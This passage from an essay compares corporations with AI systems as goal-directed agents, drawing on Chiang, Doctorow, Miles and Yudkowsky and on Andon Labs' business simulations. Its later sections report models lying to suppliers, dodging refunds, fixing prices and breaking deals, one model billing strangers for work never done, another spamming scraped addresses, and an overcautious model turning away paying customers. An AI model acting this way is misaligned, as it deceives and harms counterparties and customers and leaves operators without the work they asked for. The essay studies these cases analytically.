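Stross and Chiang both describe corporations as doing great harm in pursuit of a goal. Neither says that corporations feel anything, and neither account requires them to. In Stross's account, corporations want revenue because those without it disappear. Chiang ends by calling for "the machines to wake up", but explains that he means corporations recognising the consequences of their behaviour, not computers becoming self-aware.

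Anyone who accepts this can't dismiss a warning about an AI system on the grounds that computers have no feelings. One of Alexander's readers, oneMerlin, argued that a corporation is a better model for AI systems than a human mind is, because human thinking depends on strong emotional responses that neither corporations nor computers will have. A company's staff do have them, however.

Someone who calls corporations slow AI can still argue that no existing AI system has a dangerous goal, or that people could easily stop one that did. They might also regard a corporation's goal as shorthand for the goals of its executives and investors, who do have feelings. Chiang leaves room for this view when he grants that corporations don't operate autonomously. But the strawberry-picking AI has no executives, and Chiang objects that it lacks insight, never that it couldn't want strawberries without feeling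 something.

### Doctorow's corporations

The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow has used the comparison especially often. *Machina economicus*, an April 2025 post on his blog Pluralistic, cited Stross and Chiang and described corporations as "immortal colony organisms" that treat human beings like gut flora. It ended with a "paperclip-maximizing corporate slow AI" that has conquered the planet.

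The same post contains a more careful argument about why online services get worse. Doctorow points out that the same people, with the same interest in profit, ran Facebook when it treated its users well and when it treated them badly. He argues that the constraints on the company changed. It faced less competition and weaker regulators, mass layoffs had left its workers with less power, and stronger intellectual property laws protected it from outside software that would have improved its service. Economists similarly predict a firm's behaviour from a fixed goal and a changing constraint. The argument also implies that good behaviour under tight constraints is weak evidence of what a company, or an AI system, would do without them.

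In April 2026 Doctorow applied the comparison to warnings about AI. He had appeared on a panel in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, who argued that the mere possibility of superhuman AI made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* replies that "limited liability corporations" are artificial life forms that have already escaped our control and captured our legislatures, agencies and courts.

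Doctorow doesn't believe that AI is intelligent or that current methods will make it so. He likens Bengio's argument to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and asks how much money people must spend before they accept that they have lost the bet. But the sums he mentions are for building AI, not for Bengio's precautions. He then offers a bargain to people worried about AI. If they first help build open, publicly owned software that would weaken the corporations, and a dangerous AI still looms after that, he will help fight it. With this bargain, Doctorow avoids the mistake Alexander criticised, because he allows that both dangers may be real and disagrees only about which to tackle first.

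Pluralistic's *Rights for robots*, from the same month, argues that a chatbot is more like a corporation than like a river system, and that neither chatbots nor corporations should have the rights of persons. Denying them those rights is compatible with thinking that they have goals. Doctorow also warns there that ascribing personalities to corporations, and calling some moral and others immoral, is a dead end. He doesn't always follow his own advice, since his post about Bengio calls corporations "remorseless, malevolent" life forms. "Remorseless" suits something that can't feel guilt, but "malevolent" suggests ill will, which a paperclip maximiser doesn't need.

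In his September 2026 column, *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) makes a different argument, about competition. He says that AI companies can't stop spending because their customers can switch to a rival's chatbot very easily. The companies would like to agree to stop competing, but antitrust law forbids it, and Chinese models that customers can run on their own computers would fill the gap. In the blog version, *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, he adds that a government that accepted superintelligence as a threat to human existence would have to let the companies cooperate. He supports this with earlier cases, including a secret agreement among large technology companies not to recruit each other's engineers.

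This explanation appeals to what companies want, and it can be tested. If Doctorow is right, the companies should favour rules that limit competition and resist equally strict rules that don't. But a company that profits from a warning may still be right, as a firm that sells smoke alarms may be right about fires. In 2017, Chiang considered a similar suspicion, that technology companies were using fear of AI to distract people from the companies' own conduct, and decided that the fears were probably genuine.

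In the blog version, Doctorow also mocks the idea that a "word-guessing program" will learn so many words that it will "wake up and devour us all". Neither the paperclip maximiser nor the corporations that he says have conquered the planet wake up in the sense of becoming conscious.

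## Where the comparison between companies and AI breaks down

Two things can have the same goal and pose very different dangers. Accepting that companies have goals doesn't settle how well they pursue those goals, or whether an AI system would pursue its goals in the same way. Miles says a corporation is "kind of" a superintelligent agent, because companies outdo any individual at some tasks but do no better than one person, or worse, at others.

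### Breadth without height

SpaceX can design a better rocket than any one engineer could, because it can assign different specialists to the engines, the aerodynamics and the electronics. Miles thinks that this makes a company's abilities much broader than a person's, but that in each speciality the company is only about as good as its best specialist.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, separates tasks that divide well among many people from tasks that don't. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But a company the size of Microsoft that needed to win at the board game Go in 2010 could have done little more than choose its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion.

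*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of one chapter of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives his terms for these differences. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects and is best at work that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't. AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety, places companies closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any existing group. To illustrate what companies lack, the site says that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

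Nobody can run that experiment, but chess players have run similar ones. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a crowd of internet players who voted on their moves. Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024, according to Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. In 2025 a crowd of more than 143,000 held Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, to a draw. TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* quotes Carlsen as saying that the crowd had played "very, very sound chess". A large group of mostly weaker players can evidently reach a champion's level, but none of these crowds went far beyond it.

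Miles also used the example of the strategy game StarCraft, which he chose in 2018 because people could still beat AI at it. He argued that a company could do no better than hire the best players, since a committee of fairly good players sharing control of an army would lose to one excellent player. His argument about committees still holds, but AI soon improved enough to make the example out of date. Smithsonian Magazine reports that DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat a professional five times in a row before losing a public game. DeepMind (2019) announced that the program ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players by October 2019.

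AlphaStar could only play StarCraft. In *JEV-Star* (2026), the general-purpose language model GPT-6 did the planning for a program that won all four of its completed matches against opponents that don't cheat, including two against the strongest such opponent built into the game. That is a small sample, and a professional would be much harder to beat. But breadth was the company's clearest advantage over software when Miles made his video, and a model that can both plan StarCraft matches and write computer code has a good deal of breadth.

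### The best of a thousand ideas

A company can't divide the work of thinking up a strategy the way it divides the design of a rocket, but it can ask many people for ideas and keep the best one. To find out how much this helps, Miles modeled the quality of each person's idea as a random draw from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. He assumed that people's ideas are independent and that the team always picks the best one.

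Two people's ideas differ on average by 2 × 20/√π, or about 22.6 points. The better idea averages half that distance above 100, so the team scores about 111. The best idea averages 131 with ten people, 150 with 100 and 165 with 1,000. The first tenfold increase in staff, from one person to ten, adds 31 points, the second adds 19 and the third adds 15. Asking all eight billion people on Earth would raise the average only to about 228. The results Miles reads out in the video are lower (107 for 2 people, 125 for 100 and 135 for 1,000) and fit a standard deviation nearer 10, but they also show diminishing returns.

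A team of 1,000 is still impressive, because one person would match its average idea only about once in 1,700 attempts. But a company would need about two million people to equal a system whose ordinary ideas scored 200. A quality superintelligence would draw its ideas from a different bell curve, whereas hiring more people only gives a company more draws from the same one.

Miles says real companies do worse than his model because people's ideas aren't independent and somebody has to recognise the best one. The table adds rough versions of both problems. In the third column, half the variance in quality comes from things everyone on the team shares, such as training. In the last column, the person who chooses also misjudges each idea by a random error with a standard deviation of 20.

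| Team size | Independent ideas, perfect choice | Half the variance shared | Half shared, and an unreliable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 105 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 113 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 126 |

When people's ideas aren't independent and the judge choosing among them is unreliable, 1,000 people do worse than ten independent people with a perfect judge. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but an unreliable judge lowers a large team's score more than a small team's, because the idea that looks best out of a thousand is often one the judge has badly overrated.

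### Knowing a good idea when you see one

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked so strange that a commentator took it for a mistake, but Miles says it more or less won the game. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000, so a company with enough Go players might have had one who suggested it. Miles argues that the company still wouldn't have played it, because the people in charge would have thought it was a blunder.

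A company can sometimes test an idea instead of judging it in advance. A supermarket, for example, can try a new layout in ten shops. Miles observes that anyone can tell a rocket design is flawed once the rocket has exploded, although finding out this way is expensive. A merger is harder to try out, so the company depends more on the judgement of whoever approves it.

Good ideas also have to reach that person. *The UFAI among us* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") argues that corporations are good at passing information down a hierarchy and poor at passing it up. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* makes a similar complaint about science, where activity can grow much faster than anyone's ability to notice what is important. He estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made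 the easy discoveries. One of them had done an early, simple experiment on graphene, a form of carbon, and found that each publishable experiment after it was much more complicated than the last. The estimate fits both explanations, so it is only weak evidence that progress is limited by people's ability to recognize important work.

### A lot of work, slowly

Miles thinks companies have high throughput, meaning they get through vast amounts of work in a given time, but also high latency, meaning they are slow to deal with any one thing. A disk sent by post is similar. If it holds a terabyte and takes two days to arrive, the data travels at an average of 5.8 megabytes a second, about 800 times as fast as over an old dial-up connection, but the recipient waits two days for the first word.

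Hiring more people doesn't solve this, because some steps have to wait for others. If a project takes one person 100 days, and 10 of those days are spent on steps that have to happen in order, then 9 people can finish it in 20 days and 90 people in 11, but no number of people can finish it in fewer than 10. A system that worked ten times as fast as a person would finish it in 10 days by itself, and 90 copies would take just over one day.

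*Superintelligence 5* gives a more everyday example. If someone steals chewing gum from a branch of the retailer Target, an employee can respond as quickly as anyone else. But the company's greater intelligence helps at that moment only if someone used it months earlier to decide where staff should stand and what they should do.

Miles thinks corporations are controllable in large part because they are slow enough that even governments can sometimes act in time to deal with them. Software might have high throughput and also react quickly. Bostrom points out that electronic components can be ten million times faster than neurons. A program may need far more steps than a brain does for the same thought, so it may not think anywhere near ten million times faster, but a much smaller advantage would be enough to outpace a legislature.

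### Hiring people and copying software

A company that wants a hundred more engineers as good as its best one has to find them, pay them and wait while they learn the job, and the people it hires have aims of their own. A developer with a program that does good engineering can run as many copies as its computers allow, and every copy has the same skills from the start. Yudkowsky adds that a company can grow only by hiring more people, who have to communicate in words, while an AI system might run one much larger mind for problems that need it.

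A company's thinking is also harder to improve than an AI model's. Yudkowsky notes that very few companies use internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. Even a company that tried to improve its thinking couldn't redesign the brains that do most of it, whereas developers can revise an AI model, possibly with the model's help.

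Copies of one model, however, have the same blind spots, so 10,000 of them may produce far fewer than 10,000 independent ideas. By the reasoning in the table, they could gain less from their numbers than a varied group of people would. They also won't necessarily cooperate, since two copies can have opposite instructions, as when one represents the buyer in a negotiation and the other represents the seller.

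### Staff who can refuse

The people in a company slow it down, but they also make it safer. Yudkowsky observes that even tobacco companies consist entirely of humans, who might balk at a plan to turn everyone into paperclips. An executive may pass up a profitable opportunity for fear of being personally liable. If a company assassinated a rival's chief executive, the employees who had taken the greatest legal risks would receive only some of the benefit. Jensen and Meckling counted managers' separate interests as a cost to shareholders, but those interests can also protect everyone else.

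The more employees know about a crime, the more likely it is that at least one will report it, as long as they decide independently. If 10,000 employees know and each has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If 10,000 copies of an AI model did the work instead, and all of them would make the same choice, with a one in 1,000 chance of choosing to report, the chance that nobody reported the crime would be 999 in 1,000.

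The same uniformity would help the public if the developer had successfully trained the model to refuse, since the company could not avoid one copy's refusal by asking another. Both calculations also describe extreme cases. Copies can behave differently when they have different instructions. Employees often share loyalty to the company, and they may have signed confidentiality agreements or have good reason to fear its lawyers.

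### Forty years of cigarettes

Companies can use their resources to make up for much of their lack of speed and brilliance. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that we should judge an organisation's intelligence only by the skills that matter to its goals. Composing bad music, for example, doesn't make an oil company worse at its business. The essay also points out that organisations can buy computers and fund AI research, so human brain size doesn't limit their intelligence. One reader objected that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns, and another replied that they rule the world anyway.

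The American cigarette industry shows what ordinary human intelligence can do with enough money. In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the leading companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. A few weeks later they published a newspaper advertisement across the country, calling people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration" in their business. They also founded a research committee, and for decades the industry told the public that nobody had proved cigarettes caused disease.

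In 1963 the general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. In 1969 an executive there wrote, also in private, "Doubt is our product." But in April 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

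The secret came out partly because two insiders exposed it. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's documents, which reached journalists and a university researcher in 1994. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, described what he knew in a television interview broadcast in 1996. By then, states were suing the tobacco industry, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 of them about $206 billion over 25 years. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had deceived the public for half a century, and described their "single-minded focus on their financial success".

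Even then, the industry was hard to control. The Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the companies sued and won in the Supreme Court in 2000. Congress gave the agency that power only in 2009. The Justice Department investigated the executives' testimony to Congress but charged none of them with perjury.

The companies did enormous harm and resisted control for decades using only ideas that people could think of, and they reacted no faster than other companies. They could pay for lawyers, lobbyists and scientists, and they could continue the same policy after executives retired. A system therefore doesn't need to be superintelligent to do the same.

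Staff did act as a check in the tobacco case, although it took about forty years. Smoking among American adults has fallen from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 11 per cent, though taxes, warnings and bans on smoking in public places also contributed. If software alone had handled Brown & Williamson's legal files, no paralegal could have copied them. Investigators might have had better records to demand, but they would first have needed a reason to ask for them.

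### When software does the company's work

To keep his comparison simple, Miles assumed that corporations don't use AI. They now do, and as they hand more of their work to AI, they differ less from AI systems.

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the human race, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders want a comfortable retirement. Then the company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with an AI system that runs businesses. Each change is profitable. Next, an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the company starts making batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies.

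Each time a company automates a job, it loses somebody who wanted something besides profit and might have objected to a harmful plan. Alexander thinks that regulating automated companies would stop being a political problem and become the scientific problem of giving AI systems the right goals, which he considers a change for the worse. He did not expect this future, mainly because he thought superintelligence would arrive before anyone could build an economy of such companies. He also argued that, barring accidents, automated companies would still trace back to human investors and customers.

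OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows how much the gap has already closed in one field. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), AI agents (copies of a model that work on a task by themselves) proved that this can happen. After hearing a rumour on Tuesday 1 September that somebody had solved two famous problems, OpenAI's staff set an unreleased model to work on the remaining ones. The agents had the proof on Saturday, about 88 hours after the first of them started.

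The group that found it had roughly 10,000 agents working at once. If all of them had worked for the whole 88 hours, that would come to 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. They produced about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, which works out at around 40 tokens a second for each agent, far faster than anyone can type. OpenAI moved agents over from other problems rather than recruiting anyone. When a better-trained version of the model became available partway through, it switched the agents to that version, whereas a company can't replace its employees' brains.

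OpenAI also tried to keep its agents from producing similar ideas. It told some groups of agents to prove that the equations can break down and others to prove that they never do, and it encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later it used its programming tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. Miles's model leaves out this kind of exchange, in which one person's second-best idea may be what someone else needs to finish a better one.

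Recognising the right answer took another 17 hours. In that time GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model already in use, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody in charge had to judge whether the proof looked plausible, so a proof as surprising as move 37 could be accepted. But even though the proof has been checked, Brumfiel (2026) reports in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians aren't learning much from the solution. Business plans have no equivalent of Lean, so a company whose AI system proposed a surprising merger would still have to rely on somebody's judgement, unless it let the system decide.

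It is hard to tell how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from the quality of each one. The model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so the agents aren't comparable to ten thousand average physicists. OpenAI also remained an ordinary company whose staff chose the problems, moved the agents around and decided when to publish. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The system therefore combined a company's money with an AI model's speed.

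OpenAI says that it monitored and isolated the agents. In principle, overseers can read everything that agents write to each other, which no company can do with its employees' conversations. But these agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours, so the overseers would have to leave most of the reading to software.

### Ability and aim

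Most of these differences affect how dangerous a goal would be rather than whether the system has one. If Pettit's robot took a whole day to reach each fallen bottle, it would still have the goal of standing the bottles up. If there were ten thousand copies of it, they would have the same goal and stand up more bottles. Miles's points about ideas and reaction times are reasons to expect that an AI system with a harmful goal would be harder to stop than a company with the same goal, but they don't support the objection that only something with feelings can want anything.

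Whether goal words apply to a system depends partly on how consistently it behaves. Yudkowsky points out that neither companies nor people meet the conditions under which an agent provably acts as if it were maximising a single quantity. Employees pursue different aims, executives are sometimes lazy in the face of competition, and hardly anyone will do whatever it takes to keep a company alive. Talk of goals would fit an AI system better than it fits most companies if all the system's copies worked steadily towards one target, and worse if the system dropped its target whenever a user changed the subject.

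A company depends on its staff, who can refuse to do harm, which makes the company less dangerous. Staff also have minds of their own, so a sceptic can say that the company's goals are really the staff's goals.

The last difference on Yudkowsky's list, which is unlike the others, is that a paperclip maximiser really is motivated to kill everyone who opposes it. This is true of the imaginary system because the people who imagined it gave it a goal with that consequence. Real AI systems may also be faster than companies and easier to copy, but it doesn't follow that they have such a goal. For example, the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem were fast and numerous, and they used those advantages to write a proof.

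## An AI model put in charge of a business

If a company's goals are its staff's goals, the company is a poor precedent for an AI system, which has no staff. A sceptic can accept everything economists say about profit-seeking firms and still hold that a firm, which feels nothing, has profit as a goal only because its managers and owners, who do have feelings, wanted profit first.

Having parts with minds can't be a general requirement for having goals, because people have goals and their cells don't have minds. List quotes Dennett's description of a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each of them a "mindless mechanism". The sceptic can reply that a person gets goals from being conscious and a firm gets them from its members. On that view, an AI system that felt nothing would have neither source.

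Researchers can partly test whether a company's goals depend on its managers' minds by putting an AI model in charge of a business, keeping the instruction to make a profit and removing the managers. If the goal of profit then stops predicting what the business does, the earlier predictions depended on the managers' minds. If it still predicts well, the sceptic can deny that the model's goal is real, but has to admit that goals can be useful for prediction without a mind to supply them.

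### Social hardware and electronic hardware

List suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, in which the hardware is social instead of electronic. He takes the idea partly from Rohit Parikh, who coined the term "social software" for procedures, such as voting systems, that work like computations carried out by people. A rule to order 200 more units whenever stock falls below 100 works the same way whether clerks follow it with paper forms or a computer runs it. According to List, agency can exist in biological, electronic or social hardware, and technology may blur the boundaries between them.

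He also points out that people constitute a company, but typically only cause an AI system. A court's verdict can't change unless something about its judges or their voting rule does, but an AI system's behaviour can vary while its designers stay the same. When the testing company Andon Labs had one model run the same simulated business several times with the same instructions, the profits differed from run to run, although nobody at Andon Labs had changed their mind.

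The lack of members helps the case for AI goals in one respect. List uses the impossibility results about voting to resist the natural suspicion that a group's goals are nothing more than its members' goals. He thinks this suspicion doesn't arise for a fairly autonomous AI system, because no human being's attitudes fix the system's attitudes. The lack of members therefore rules out saying that an AI system's goals are only its members' goals, but it also removes one possible source of goals, and it doesn't show that the system has any.

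AI models learn from text that people wrote, so a model may well have picked up its bargaining habits from human salespeople. A sceptic might say that the goals therefore belong to those people, but List compares this kind of causal link with parenthood. The model still does its own bargaining, just as a daughter does after learning to haggle from her mother.

The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä also compared robots with groups, but argued in 2019 that neither is morally responsible for what it does. Their argument draws on Alfred Mele's view that people's autonomy depends partly on how they got their values. In Mele's example, a dean wants the philosopher Beth to work as hard as her colleague Ann, so he arranges for brainwashers to give Beth Ann's values overnight. Beth then works as hard as Ann and for the same reasons, but Ann developed her values herself. Hakli and Mäkelä think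 robots are like Beth, and that even a robot with every ability that responsibility requires would lack autonomy because engineers gave it its values.

List observes that judges don't require defendants to have controlled the whole process that formed their characters. This is true of an ordinary upbringing, but a judge might well excuse somebody in Beth's position, so whether an AI can be blamed depends largely on whether its training is more like an upbringing or like brainwashing. A model has no values before its first training, just as a newborn has none, whereas the brainwashers overwrote values that Beth already had. A developer who retrains a finished model to give it different values comes closer to what the dean did. The dispute is about blame, and either way Beth wants to work hard, so anyone competing with her for a job should plan for that.

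### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs published its first simulated business, Vending-Bench, in 2025 and has since replaced it with a harder version. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, the instructions tell the model that it is an AI agent called Charles Paxton, who manages a vending machine in San Francisco. Its primary goal is to maximise profits and its bank balance over one year, and only the balance on the last day counts.

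The model starts with $500. It searches for wholesalers, haggles with them by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine, and can keep notes and set itself reminders. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or advertise one thing and deliver another, and reliable ones can go out of business. Customers write to demand refunds. Running the business for a year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

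The machine's location costs $2 a day, so the model needs sales to keep paying the fee. If it sold nothing, its $500 would last 250 days. The simulation ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row.

Early models often lost track of what they were doing. In one run of the original Vending-Bench, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that the business had failed and tried to close it. When the daily fees continued, it tried to report them to the FBI, which nobody could have predicted from the goal of profit.

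Recent models keep pursuing the goal for much longer. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, about 31 times its starting money. Andon Labs found that the best models worked at a steady rate all year and bought stock cheaply, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers. Haggling, switching supplier, restocking before a hot weekend and raising a price have little in common except that each tends to increase the balance, so the goal ties together otherwise unrelated episodes, as Bennett's test requires.

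### Suppliers, customers and rivals

The instructions don't mention lying, but several models lied to get better prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Models often misremember prices, and this definition separates those accidents, which come from a faulty picture of the world like that of Pettit's robot in odd lighting, from cases where a model has the right figure and writes a different one.

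In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda and had failed to get its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its last distributor had charged. It also said that the distributor had supplied it for months, when it had been about three weeks.

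Customers fared badly too. Claude World, an unofficial website about Anthropic's models, quotes the review that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 wrote at the end of its simulated year. The review listed "refund avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars.

In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other and trade, but each gets its own score. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in the summer of 2026 in which Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, wrote to each other under pseudonyms. According to a TechCrunch passage that Reece (2026) quotes, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

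The goal of profit explains both moves. Suppose three machines with the same price each get a third of the sales. A bottle earns 65 cents at $2.15 and 64 cents at $2.14. If total sales stay the same, the cut raises Sol's profit if it increases Sol's share from 33.3 per cent to about 33.9 per cent, at least until the other two find out. An observer who thought Sol wanted high prices would have predicted the proposal but not the cut, and one who thought it wanted low prices would not have predicted the proposal.

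TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 dropped one deal with Kimi K3 and didn't mention it for a week, while both of Kimi's competitors undercut it. Opus 5 also went into wholesale without being told to, offering rivals bulk discounts if they let it set their retail prices.

The table shows how four models behaved under the same instructions. The balances come from the version without competitors.

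| Model | Average balance after a year | Suppliers | Fixing prices with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied about rival quotes and kept goods it hadn't paid for | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Falsely claimed to have better offers | In all six games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied, and made hiding duplicate deliveries a written policy | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied about past prices | Considered and rejected it about 30 times |

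GPT-6 Astra made more money than any of these, and Andon Labs says it never lied. So a model can pursue profit effectively without deceiving anyone, and knowing that "it wants profit" is not enough to predict that it will deceive. Honest models don't always do well, though. In Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, the model showed none of its predecessors' deception, but it fell for scam suppliers and earned much less than they had. The next model, Claude Fable 5, was deceptive again. In one run described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could control the competitor's prices.

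Opus 5.5's refusals to fix prices are a problem for the view that it cares only about its balance. But a firm may also turn down a profitable cartel because cartels are illegal, and economists would treat the law as a constraint on a firm that still wants profit. Opus 5.5 can be described the same way, as long as those describing it can say in advance what else the constraint forbids. For example, if Opus 5.5 objects to collusion in general, it should also refuse to rig bids at an auction.

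### Shops with real money

A simulated supplier loses nothing when a model lies to it. Andon Labs and others have also put models in charge of real businesses, with much less impressive results.

In Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs began in 2025, a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, but Claude only said that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and staff repeatedly talked it into giving discounts.

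IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) attributes the losses in this first phase to compounding mistakes and discounts. The business did better in a second phase, with a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles, including an AI chief executive. Since all of these changed together, nobody can tell how much each helped.

The discounts are poor evidence that Claude was aiming at profit. They would make more sense if it were trying to please whoever was talking to it, and Anthropic suspected that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. Human shopkeepers can also have a conflict between pleasing customers and making a profit, but they usually notice when they are losing money.

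Andon Labs later installed more machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven, in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, where AI agents made all the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs to restock the machines. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Andon Labs later gave an agent named Mona the lease, the budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm.

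Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". After 72 hours, none had any revenue. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its service providers blocked it. It then used the payment company Stripe to invoice strangers a total of $12,431 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. Another model, Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam.

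Qwen's switch from emails to invoices is what one would expect of something that wanted money and had few scruples. But almost all the agents chose to spend most of the 72 hours asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight, which is hard to reconcile with trying to make as much money as possible. In an earlier test, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model had a working phone app, $350 and 24 hours to grow the business as much as it could. It spent about $100, brought in no new revenue and increased users from 61 to 66.

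The most recent test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, in which models invented their own businesses and competed to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each ran five businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money.

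| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it did the least. It spent only $65 on advertising for each business, refused to accept websites' terms of service on the businesses' behalf, and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. In the vending simulation, the older GPT-6 Astra had come first by trading all year.

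The same goal, profit, could explain both results. An idle vending machine loses $2 a day and eventually goes bankrupt, while an idle website costs almost nothing. A system that wants profit but expects to lose money on most customers should therefore trade when running the vending machine but hold back when running the website. But excessive caution would explain Astra's second result equally well, and turning away paying customers looks more like caution than a calculation about profit.

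Fable seems to have lost money more because of poor skill than because of its aims. All its sales came through Google advertisements, and only 1.7 per cent of clicks led to a purchase, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. Judging by its revenue and losses, it spent about $1,700. At the human rate, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue, so it would almost have broken even if the extra orders cost little to fulfil.

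### Whose goal is it?

In the simulation, only the model works towards a higher balance. Nobody at Andon Labs wants the imaginary balance to go up. They want to find out how high it will go, and an honest failure would be as useful to them as a success. Because people supplied the goal in all these tests, a sceptic might say that Charles Paxton's wish for profit is really Andon Labs' wish, just as a firm's might be its shareholders'. That could be true of the café, but it doesn't fit the simulation.

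Pettit's bottle robot also got its goal from somebody else, as does an employee whose manager sets a sales target. Where a goal came from doesn't settle whether a system has it, but it does affect how to remove it. An operator can remove a harmful goal that came from the prompt by editing the prompt, but a goal that came from training would remain.

The instructions can't fully explain the behavior, because models with the same instructions behaved differently. Opus 5 joined cartels, Opus 5.5 refused to, and GPT-6 Astra earned more than either without lying. The aim may have come from the prompt, but the choice of means depended on the model. List says that an agent controls its actions only if its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. This suggests a way to test how much the aim affected a model's behavior. Researchers could tell Opus 5.5 to aim for satisfied customers instead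 of profit and change nothing else. If it kept inventing quotes at the same rate, profit was not the reason it invented them.

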